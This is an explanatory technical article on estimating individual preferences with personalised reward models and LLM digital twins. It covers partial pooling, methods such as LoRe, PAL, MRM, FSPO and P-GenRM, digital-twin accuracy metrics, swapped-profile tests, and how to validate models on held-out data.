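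### How much weight to give one person's answers

Let μ be the average preference in the population and τ² the variance of people's true preferences around it. A person's individual answers vary around that person's true preference with variance σ². The average of n answers therefore misses the true preference with variance σ²/n, while the population mean misses it with variance τ². The mixed estimate is

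estimate = w × the person's own average + (1 − w) × μ

The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error is

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

This is smallest when w × σ²/n = (1 − w) × τ², which gives

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

The remaining squared error is (1 − w) × τ². The table shows results for τ² = 1 and σ² = 4. The fourth column uses a population mean estimated from only ten other readers, with four answers each.

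| Answers from this reader | w | Squared error, own average only | Squared error, ten other readers | Squared error, population mean known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With four answers from this reader and data from ten other readers, the error is 0.55. Replacing the ten with the whole population lowers it to 0.50, and no amount of data about other people can lower it further. Keeping the ten and collecting eight more answers from this reader would lower it to 0.26.

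Partial pooling also biases estimates more for people whose preferences are further from the average. Suppose the average reader rates detailed answers one point higher, but this reader rates them one point lower. With four answers, the estimate averages 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, which implies indifference and is one point too high. With 36 answers, the average estimate is −0.8.

Using the group's data makes the estimate for this reader worse on average, with an expected squared error of 1.25 under partial pooling and 1.00 without it. With four answers, partial pooling lowers the expected error for readers within about 1.7 points of the mean and raises it for the rest, about one reader in 12.

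For preference pairs, a developer can get a similar effect by replacing the ordinary penalty, which pulls each weight towards zero, with λ/2 × (weight − population's average weight)², where λ is 1/τ². The new penalty pulls each weight towards the population's average. The value σ² = 4 is realistic here. If two options differ by one unit of a single feature and the choice is nearly 50–50, one pair gives about as much information about the feature's weight as one measurement with a variance of 4.

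The developer also has to estimate τ², which requires several answers each from many people.

### Shared scores and prototypes

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that gives each answer several base scores, using the same scoring functions for all users. This is meant to avoid fitting a whole network to one person's few choices. Each user has a set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of its base scores.

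Suppose one base score rewards detail and the other rewards brevity. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for brevity, and answer B scores 1 and 2. A reader with weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on brevity gives A 2.6 points and B 1.2, so the model predicts an 80% chance that the reader chooses A. For a reader with the weights reversed, the chance is 40%. For a new reader, the developer keeps the base scores fixed and fits only the weights. With two base scores, the developer has to fit only one number, because the weights add up to 1.

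LoRe doesn't pull a new user's weights towards the group's average, so if the reader's only recorded choice is A over B, the loss is smallest when all the weight is on detail. The limits on the weights bound the error, but the estimate is still extreme for one based on a single choice.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses prototypes instead. In one version, a shared network places answers in a space where distance reflects how differently people regard them. Each user has an ideal point, and the model predicts that the user will prefer the answer closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototype points that all users share, so only the weights are personal. In another version, the ideal point depends on the prompt.

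Prototypes can work better than a population mean when people form distinct groups. Suppose half of readers have a preference of +1 for detail and half have −1. The mean is zero and τ² is 1, so a reader whose four answers average +1 gets a partially pooled estimate of 0.5. A model that includes both groups assigns the reader an 88% chance of belonging to the first, which gives an estimate of 0.76.

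PAL picked the preferred summary 91.6% of the time for new users after seeing only ten choices from each, compared with 55.4% for an unpersonalised model. But this test was unusually easy because it used a version of a Reddit summary dataset in which the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority always prefers the shorter one. In principle, a single choice is therefore enough to tell which group someone belongs to.

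### Learning a starting point

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines base scores like LoRe's with starting weights that all users share. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), adapts to a new user by adjusting those weights in one or a few small steps to better fit the user's choices.

Training simulates the arrival of new users. It adapts the weights to 10% of a user's training pairs, measures the loss on the other 90%, then adjusts the starting weights and base scores to reduce that loss. Researchers call this meta-learning because it trains the model to adapt to new users instead of fitting one fixed set of preferences.

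A single step from a shared starting point acts like partial pooling. In the normal model, a step of size α from the population mean gives

w = α × n/σ²

With σ² = 4 and four answers, a step size of 0.5 gives the correct w of 0.5. With eight answers, the correct w is 0.67, but the same step size gives 1, which puts no weight on the group. The best step size therefore depends on how many answers the new user has given.

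Cai and colleagues tested MRM, LoRe and PAL on new users in PRISM and in the Reddit summary dataset, this time with people's actual choices. Half of the users supplied the training data. The models adapted to each remaining user with half of that person's PRISM conversations (about three) or with 50 Reddit pairs. The table shows average accuracy on those users' other choices. The Reddit results are for models trained on 100 pairs from each training user.

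| Model | New PRISM users | New Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% |

PAL did worse than the pooled model on both datasets, and LoRe did worse on PRISM. MRM beat the pooled model by only about one percentage point. Without a learned starting point for each user's weights, MRM's accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's. Using more than two base scores brought no noticeable improvement. That could mean people's tastes differ in only a few ways, or that there is too little data per person to detect more.

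During training, MRM also gives extra weight to users whose choices it predicts badly. This could help people with unusual tastes, but it also increases the influence of people who answer inconsistently. On new PRISM users, it raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth from 37.2% to 37.9%.

Chance could explain an accuracy below 50% for these people, even if the model does not get their tastes backwards. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for everyone and each person has 20 independent test pairs. The worst-scoring tenth would then average about 46%. If several pairs came from the same set of ratings, so that the 20 carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the average would be about 37%.

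### Language models that read a person's choices

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) personalises a chatbot's answer to a new question by putting four to eight of the user's earlier choices in the prompt, without fitting any parameters to that user. Training repeatedly selects a user, puts some of their preference pairs in the prompt, and teaches the model to favour the answer they preferred in another pair.

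Answers to N fixed either-or questions can form at most 2^N patterns, so four questions can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, and eight can distinguish at most 256. The model has to infer everything else about the person from what it learned about other users.

Singh and colleagues simulated those other users by having language models write user descriptions and generate more than a million preferences. In a test with 1,500 simulated users, where the test users and questions were new to the model, a language model judge preferred FSPO's answers to the original chatbot's 82.6% of the time. Another model, apparently trained with the same loss but without users' earlier choices, won 72.4% of its comparisons with the original chatbot. About two thirds of FSPO's improvement over 50% may therefore come from writing better answers in general.

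In a study with 50 real people and 11 questions, FSPO won 68% of comparisons with the original chatbot and 72% with a version fine-tuned on example answers. These results are encouraging, but the study has the same problem. The researchers could have measured the value of personalisation more directly by also showing participants answers personalised to somebody else.

In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model infers a user's preferences from three of their earlier preference pairs and any preferences they have stated. It writes a short persona and a weighted list of criteria for the current question, then scores the candidate answers against the list. The list can change with the topic. In one example, a user's criteria for a discussion of moral responsibility gave openness to several viewpoints a weight of 15 out of 100. For a music recommendation, values and openness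 together had a weight of 10.

P-GenRM also borrows from similar users. It groups the personas into 50 clusters, assigns the user to the nearest one, and scores the answers again using the preferences of the most similar people in it. The final score is

average score from the user's own personas + average score from similar users

The two averages count equally, so in effect w is always 0.5, however much the model knows about the user.

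Zhang and colleagues varied how many times the model wrote a persona for the user and how many similar users it consulted. They tested this on conversations from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The data had been filtered to include users whose choices seemed especially suited to personalisation.

| Personas written for the user | Similar users consulted | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
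|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding eight similar users to 16 personas improved accuracy, but writing 16 more personas for the user improved it nearly as much. The difference between the two results is well within the standard errors, about 1.7 points for Chatbot Arena and 0.7 for PRISM. Scores from similar users alone were much less accurate. Using 16 similar users instead of eight also lowered accuracy, probably because the additional people were less like the user.

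Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one earlier choice to 72.7% with three, then stayed about the same with four. The model may be unable to use the extra information from a fourth choice, so the plateau doesn't show that three choices reveal everything about a person.

The evidence for new users is weak. Zhang and colleagues gave P-GenRM three past questions from each user in a new dataset and had it score answers from six chatbots. They then compared its overall ranking of the chatbots with one produced by three other language models. P-GenRM's average rank correlation over three topics was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a much larger model. With six chatbots, the smallest possible change in one topic's correlation is 0.057, which would change the average by 0.019, the full difference between the two models. The test also didn't include any choices made by the users themselves,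 and a ranking of chatbots across many users doesn't show whether a model can predict one person's preferences.

### Errors that borrowing adds

In the normal model, the pull towards the group weakens as a person supplies more data. But if the base scores leave out something the person cares about, the resulting error can remain even with unlimited data.

Suppose one base score adds an answer's accuracy and length, and the other subtracts its length from its accuracy. However the model weights these two scores for a reader, the combined score gives accuracy a weight of 1, length a weight between −1 and 1, and humour no weight. If two equally accurate answers differ in length by one unit, a reader with a weight of −2 on length would choose the shorter one 88% of the time, but the model can't predict more than 73%.

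Because the model has no way to represent humour, it predicts a 50% chance for each of two answers that differ only in humour, although a reader with a weight of 1 on humour would choose the funnier one 73% of the time. The model may also infer a spurious preference for length. If humour and length have a correlation of 0.5 in this reader's pairs, the best available length weight is about 0.5 even if the reader doesn't care about length. The model then predicts a 62% chance that the reader will choose the longer of two equally funny answers.

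A developer can add more base scores, but then has to estimate more weights from each person's few choices. The base scores are also likely to leave out rare tastes. LoRe's training counts every user equally, so a taste found in one person in 1,000 affects the loss for only 0.1% of users.

Borrowing can also pass on the group's persistent correlations. Suppose travellers in one city have an average weight of 0.5 on lobby size, which again stands in for unmeasured service. They all see the same hotels, so their lobby weights have a variance of only 0.04. One traveller moves to an old town where lobby size is unrelated to service. With σ² = 4, w is only 0.29 after 41 choices there, so the estimated lobby weight is still about 0.35. The estimate would fall to 0.25 only after 100 choices.

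The low variance makes the group's weight look reliable, but here it only shows that the travellers' data share the same flaw.

Simulated users can introduce correlations of their own. Singh and colleagues built each user description from an age, a gender and a location. They suggest that an online video might suit a younger person who wants to learn to cook, while a recipe book or a class might suit an older one. A model trained on such examples could infer someone's age from their other choices and recommend a recipe book to an older person who prefers videos. The researchers partly counteracted this by choosing some preferences at random when a description didn't determine them, then adding those preferences to the description.

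### Which tastes go together

To borrow data well, a model has to know which tastes tend to occur in the same people. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that no number of anonymous preference pairs can provide this information.

Suppose people choose between detailed prose, a detailed list and a short answer. In one population, people's tastes for the three are unrelated. In another, anyone who likes detailed prose likes the detailed list almost exactly as much, but their taste for short answers is unrelated. If all three are equally popular on average, people in both populations split 50–50 between any two of them.

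But the populations differ in how well one choice predicts another. Someone who chooses detailed prose over a short answer has a two-thirds chance of also choosing the detailed list over the short answer in the first population, and will almost certainly do so in the second. A model fitted to anonymous pairs can't determine which prediction is right.

The difference shows up when people pick the best of all three answers. People in the first population choose each answer a third of the time. People in the second choose the short answer half the time and one of the two detailed answers the other half.

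Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that the values people place on the options follow a joint normal distribution. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same results in every pairwise comparison. Choices of the best of three options determine both the averages and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

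In one simulation, the options were equally popular and people's tastes for them were strongly correlated. Each model received one person's ranking of four options and predicted that person's choice between two others. A model trained on anonymous pairs was right 50% of the time, and one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. In real data on sushi, jokes and films, some options were more popular than others, so the best-of-three model was at most about two percentage points more accurate than a standard model that ignores correlations.

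LoRe, PAL and MRM avoid the problem because their training data record which choices came from the same person. If someone chooses the short answer over the detailed prose in one comparison and over the detailed list in another, those two choices give the same information as choosing it from all three, provided their tastes didn't change in between.

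## How accurately current models predict individuals

A digital twin is a language model that is given information about a particular person and instructed to answer questions as that person would. Toubia, Gui and colleagues built twins of 2,058 Americans and reported a score of 0.88 (*Twin-2K-500*, 2025). Peng, Gui and colleagues tested twins of people from the same group and reported a score of 0.20 (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025).

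The gap between 0.88 and 0.20 comes mostly from the use of different measures. The 0.88 is the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers, and the 0.20 is a correlation across people. The twins' raw accuracy was similar in both studies, 0.72 in the first and 0.75 in the second, so the differences in the questions asked explain little of the gap.

### Two ways to calculate a correlation

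In this invented table, four hotel guests rate how important three things are to them, from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the guest's rating and then the model's prediction.

| Guest | Trouser press | Gym | Clean room | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 7 | 1.00 |
| Second | 3 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 7 | 0.76 |
| Third | 1 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 7 / 5 | 0.98 |
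| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The correlation across questions averages 0.81, because the model predicts that a clean room matters more than a trouser press, and all four guests agree. The correlation across people is zero in every column. Guests who care more about the gym, for example, don't get higher predictions for it.

A model that predicted 2, 4 and 6 for every guest would do even better across questions, with an average correlation of 0.93. Its correlation across guests can't be calculated because its predictions don't vary between them, so Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

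A hotel that wants to rank amenities for one guest needs a model to order that guest's answers across questions correctly. But the model may score high on this only because it captures what most guests want.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports how well simulations of 1,052 US adults predicted five personality traits. Simulations given only demographic details reached a correlation of 0.73 with people's real scores, yet their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculate correlations across questions for each participant, which would explain how the correlation could be high despite this error. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism (the averages in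 Twin-2K-500 were 4.0 and 2.7), so a model can get the pattern roughly right without distinguishing one person from another.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, scored the same twins across questions and across people, using the Twin-2K-500 data and several language models. Correlations across questions were medium to large. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

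### Dividing by people's own consistency

Toubia and colleagues asked each participant about 500 questions over three surveys, then repeated 88 of them in a fourth survey a few weeks later. Each digital twin used one person's answers to the other questions to predict that person's answers to these 88. The repeated questions covered classic decision-making experiments and whether the person would buy various products at given prices.

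For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is the share of matching answers. For scales, it is 1 minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale, so a prediction of 6 for an answer of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7%. People's own second answers, scored against their first ones in the same way, averaged 81.7%. This is their test–retest consistency, and

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the model / test–retest consistency

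which gives 0.88. The division makes allowance for people who don't repeat their own answers, since a model can't be expected to match every one of them.

However, normalised accuracy can exceed 1. In the earlier example where everybody picks answer A 60% of the time, a model that always predicts A is right more often (60%) than people repeat their own answers (52%). Its normalised accuracy is 1.15, although it has no information about any individual. Consistency also depends on the delay between surveys. People may remember their first answers if the delay is short and change their minds if it is long.

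A bigger problem is that normalised accuracy gives full credit for guessing. Random answers scored 59.2% on the 88 questions, which is a normalised accuracy of 72%. The twins' normalised accuracy was 88%, but they covered only 56% of the distance from random guessing to people's own consistency.

Random guessing is also easy to beat without knowing anything about a person. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 7, random guesses score 62% on average, and guessing 4 every time scores 71%.

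Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen versions of the twins, with different models and ways of presenting the survey answers, and all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. Some errors seem to come from the language model's general training. For example, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number when asked how many African countries are in the United Nations. About 45% of the participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried its own risk of death, compared with 4% of their twins.

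### What a model scores without information about the person

The profile-free baseline is the accuracy reached by a model that is told nothing about the person. Subtracting it shows how much the personal information added:

share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) / (test–retest consistency − baseline)

Park and colleagues report enough figures to calculate this. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys and experiments, and repeated the main measures two weeks later. The simulations predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. The baseline is the sample's most common answer to each question. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

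| Prediction based on | Exact matches | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same, after training on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

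Predicting from demographics is almost no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while predicting from the interview closes half the gap that such guessing leaves. Demographics look better on the normalised scale, where they score about four fifths as high as the interview and surveys together.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, quote lower normalised figures from an earlier version of the study: 0.83 for the interview, 0.86 with survey answers added, and 0.74 for demographics. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026.

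The interview results are good evidence that a language model can use information about a particular person. Even when a random 80% of each transcript was removed, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so the simulations kept about three quarters of their gain over the baseline.

Part of the gain came from answers people had already given in different words. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but estimate that the transcripts still contain the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions studying full time probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor. Using the interview this way is legitimate, but it doesn't show that a model could predict preferences on topics the person never discussed.

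Richer information didn't help predict people's choices in games played for real money. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using the choices people made when they played a second time gave 0.21.

### Digital twins on new questions

Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each participant's digital twin was based on that person's earlier answers to over 500 questions.

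| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.001 |

The full twins were only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the profile-free model, and their advantage over demographics could easily be due to chance. They did better on correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Some of that correlation doesn't depend on knowing the person, since the profile-free model reached 0.080. It did so because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

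Noise in people's answers lowers these correlations, but it can't explain most of the shortfall. If answers had a test–retest correlation of 0.5, correcting for this noise would raise a correlation of 0.197 to only about 0.28.

Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while a full twin might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the full twin gets the difference between the two people right. Subtracting one point from both of the twin's predictions would make them correct, and a developer could estimate that correction from other people's answers to the same question. Zhang and Ma tried a similar correction on predicted personality scores and found that it reduced errors.

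The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues treat this as a distortion and suggest matching the spread of human answers as a benchmark for progress. That makes sense for simulating a population, but it can make predictions for individuals worse. If predictions have the right average, a correlation of r with people's answers, and a spread of s times theirs, the squared error relative to predicting the average for everyone is

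1 + s² − 2rs

With r = 0.2, the error is smallest at s = 0.2, where it is 0.96. Matching the human spread (s = 1) raises the error to 1.6, which is far worse than giving everyone the same answer. A model with weak evidence about a person should keep its predictions close to the average, as in partial pooling.

Peng and colleagues also found that the full twins' answers were closer to the profile-free model's answers than to those of the people they represented, and closest to the demographic model's. They conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes. That may be right, but two versions of one language model share many errors, and people's answers contain noise that neither version can predict. Even a fairly good twin might therefore give answers closer to another version's than to the person's.

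Still, a model can pass this test. Park and colleagues' simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the answers of a simulation with no profile 64% of the time. Simulations based only on demographics matched the person's answers 61% of the time and the no-profile simulation's answers 75% of the time.

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 set to give its most likely answer. So the better results from Park and colleagues may be due more to the questions than to the newer model. People's responses in new experiments on privacy or hiring algorithms are probably harder to predict from their past than their answers to ordinary survey questions about their life and politics.

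Kinzinger and Hartmann's results also suggest that accuracy depends on which questions are asked. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, using three freely available language models, and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times what Peng and colleagues found, but the best accuracy, 78.8%, was only slightly higher than theirs. The survey covers employment, family and household equipment, where one answer can almost determine another.

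### Average scores and unusual people

A model can have a low average error even if it gives nearly everyone a typical answer. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. They compared the trait scores, which run from 1 to 5, with the person's real scores.

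For openness, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50 points and Gemma, a much smaller model, 0.49. Drawing a score at random from the distribution in a large reference population gave an error of 0.68. Gemma and Llama had an error of only 0.47 when they answered the test without seeing any posts, so the models' advantage over random draws may not have come from the posts.

A random draw is also a weak baseline. If scores are normally distributed, its average error is √2 times the average error from predicting the population mean for everyone. Predicting the mean would therefore have given an error of about 0.48 if these users resembled the reference population.

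GPT-4's average error for openness was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. A developer who looked only at the overall average of 0.50 wouldn't notice how badly the model misjudged the least open users. Giving the model longer extracts from a person's posts didn't reliably reduce the error.

The posts seemed to help in some cases. Llama's error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 without them to 0.68 with them. But a random draw from the population has an error of only 0.75, so Llama's default answers were very unusual. Posts by anyone might have made its answers more typical.

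The sample was small and the models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison with and without posts is still worth repeating on newer models.

### A benchmark whose best score used no profile

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict which of two answers suits a particular user. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, along with that user's earlier posts and a list of what they wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and another written to avoid them.

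Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%, with no user profile. Guessing would score 50%, so a model can get about halfway from guessing to a perfect score on this benchmark without any personal information.

Ma and colleagues explain that the personal criteria partly overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone, such as a clear structure and practical advice. In their example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. The preferred answer recommended a well-prepared conversation, while the other drifted into technical details, so most readers would probably prefer the first too.

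The way the pairs were made may also contribute. Human evaluators gave both the preferred and the rejected answers high marks for general quality, but the rejected ones scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. A simple classifier based only on how often an answer used common words such as "the" and "of" identified the preferred answers with 61% to 65% accuracy.

Ma and colleagues argue that reward models don't depend on such stylistic cues, because rewording all the answers changed six models' accuracy by no more than 2.1 percentage points. This is fairly convincing evidence that the models don't depend on wording, but rewording an answer without changing its meaning also preserves any difference in helpfulness that the models might rely on.

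When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to preferences that are truly personal. But the answers were written using those same criteria, so the result shows that the pairs are consistent. It doesn't show how much of the gap a model could close by reading the user's past posts.

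Adding those posts directly to the input made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues blame this on the models' training, which didn't include such histories. Using a separate model to first turn the posts into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a profile.

They also trained five kinds of reward model on other data, each with and without a short description of the user. The table shows average accuracy across the three subject areas for two sizes of the underlying language model.

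| Method | 3 billion parameters, without → with description | 8 billion parameters, without → with description |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% → 68.5% | 59.2% → 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% → 66.1% | 64.3% → 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% → 56.3% | 64.2% → 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% → 52.7% | 49.9% → 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% → 67.1% | 60.2% → 59.9% |

The user description helped four of the five methods with the larger model but only two with the smaller one, and the best result in the table came without it. Even that result isn't a clean baseline without user information because, according to the paper's appendix, the Bradley–Terry and SynthesizeMe models "without" a description still received some other information about the user.

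The low scores for personalised methods also need a caveat, because the benchmark has only one question per user. Methods such as PAL normally learn a person's position among shared prototypes from several of that person's choices. Ma and colleagues had to replace this step with a network that estimates the position from the user's five most recent posts. PAL's 49.9% therefore doesn't show how well the original method works when it has someone's past choices.

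### Giving the model somebody else's history

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a person's profile can't show whether an improvement comes from information about that person, because any profile might help, for example by showing what kind of people use the service. A swapped-profile test adds a third condition, in which the model receives another person's history but still has to predict the original person's choices. If the model was using information about the individual, its accuracy should fall.

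These invented results show how to interpret the test:

| No profile | Another person's profile | Own profile | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 70% | The profile helps, but not because of whose it is |
| 60% | 55% | 70% | The model uses information about the person |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | The model uses personal information, but the longer input costs as much accuracy as it gains |

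In the third case, a comparison of only the first and last conditions would suggest that the profile has no effect.

A model can be less accurate with the wrong person's profile than with no profile, because it predicts that other person's choices. In the earlier population, 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. A model that infers preferences perfectly from profiles is right 100% of the time with the correct profile, 60% with no profile, and 52% with a random other person's profile, because two random people make the same choice 52% of the time.

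Using another person's profile lowers accuracy less when people agree more. If answers were split 90–10, accuracy with another person's profile would still be 82%. A small fall can therefore mean either that the model ignores the profile or that people mostly want the same thing. Looking only at questions the two people answered differently helps distinguish these explanations.

Swapping profiles also shows that the model's predictions in the table of hotel guests were no more useful for the right guests than for the wrong ones. Swapping the first two guests' predictions with each other, and doing the same for the last two, raises the average correlation across questions from 0.81 to 0.91 and leaves accuracy at 83% on the scale that Toubia and colleagues use.

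The result also depends on whose profile is swapped in. A random stranger usually differs in age, education and politics, so a model that relies only on demographic stereotypes will lose accuracy and appear to use information about the individual. A stricter test swaps in the profile of someone with the same demographic details. If accuracy still falls, the model has used something about the person beyond those details.

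## How to validate a model for one person

A model that passes the swapped-profile test has used information about the right person. But it may still fail when that person asks about a new topic or when it must pick one option out of hundreds. What a test can show depends first on which of the person's choices the developer holds out.

### Four ways to split the data

| Held-out data | Question the test answers |
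|---|---|
| Random pairs | How well does the model predict more choices of the same kind? |
| Everything from some people | How well will it work for somebody new? |
| Everything from a person on some topics | Does what it learned about the person carry over to other topics? |
| Each person's latest choices | Does it predict what the person will want next? |

Holding out random pairs for testing usually gives the highest accuracy, because the test pairs come from the same people, topics and months as the training pairs. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes the task of predicting an Amazon customer's star rating from the text of the review. Models were less accurate for reviewers who weren't in the training data. Testing a personalised model on new people also requires splitting each person's choices into those the model adapts to and those it has to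 predict.

Splitting by date matters when tastes change. Suppose a traveller gets a well-paid job in June and stops caring about price. A random split of the year's bookings puts some of the later bookings in the training data, so the model can score well despite a change it could not have predicted. Training on January to May and testing on the rest of the year would reveal the problem.

A developer can combine these splits. If a chatbot already has data on its users and will have new conversations with them, the best test is to hold out each user's latest conversations in full.

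### Leakage between related pairs

Suppose a participant rates the four answers in a PRISM opening turn 90, 70, 50 and 30, which gives six preference pairs. A random split of these pairs might put 90 against 70 and 70 against 50 in the training data, and 90 against 50 in the test data, where the preference can be inferred from the two training pairs.

If each pair has an 80% chance of going into the training data, about 36% of the test pairs follow from training pairs in this way. A program that only looked up and chained the training pairs would get those right and, by guessing the rest, reach 68% accuracy. That is higher than any accuracy for new PRISM users in the comparison of MRM, LoRE and PAL, but the program would be useless in a new conversation.

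The remedy is to put all the pairs from one conversation in either the training set or the test set. *Small Is Enough* (2026) applies the same rule to models that rewrite AI-edited text in a person's own style. Several AI-edited versions of a paragraph share one correct output, the person's original, so they all go in the same set.

Copies can also leak between datasets that look separate. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) compared the full text of every dialogue in four datasets and found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues in DailyDialog also appeared in its training data. Exact matching misses a copy with one word changed, so some developers look for shared runs of words instead. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 673 prompts from the RewardBench test set shared a run of more than seven words with prompts in its own training data. Models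 retrained on the cleaned data scored higher, so overlapping prompts don't always inflate a result. The training data may have paired those prompts with different answers.

### How little one person's test set shows

Suppose a model predicts 15 of a person's 20 held-out comparisons correctly. Its observed accuracy p is 75%, but its true accuracy for this person could be very different. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

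(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of comparisons and z is 1.96. For 15 out of 20 it runs from 53% to 89%.

| Correct predictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% |
| 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% |
| 30 of 40 | 60% to 86% |
| 75 of 100 | 66% to 82% |
| 750 of 1,000 | 72% to 78% |

Holding out half of a typical PRISM participant's pairs leaves about 20 for testing. If these carry only as much information as ten independent pairs, the confidence interval for accuracy widens to between 44% and 92%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

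Comparing two models on one person is harder still. Suppose a personalised model gets 15 of the 20 pairs right and a pooled model gets 13. Only the pairs on which they disagree help show which model is better. If they disagree on four and the personalised model is right on three, that is weak evidence in its favour, because four fair coin flips give at least three heads 31% of the time.

Suppose the personalised model is truly five percentage points better and the two models disagree on 15% of pairs. A developer would need about 470 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hardly anyone will answer that many questions, so showing that personalisation helps requires data from many people.

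Other people's results can also narrow the interval for one person. If accuracy averages 68% across users, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, partial pooling moves this person's estimate from 75% to about 71% and narrows the interval to 58–83%. This is reasonable only if nothing suggests that this person is unusual.

### Errors by person

Suppose a model predicts 75% of choices correctly for 90% of its users and 40% for the other 10%. Its average accuracy is 71.5%, which doesn't show that 10% of users would do better with the opposite of what it recommends.

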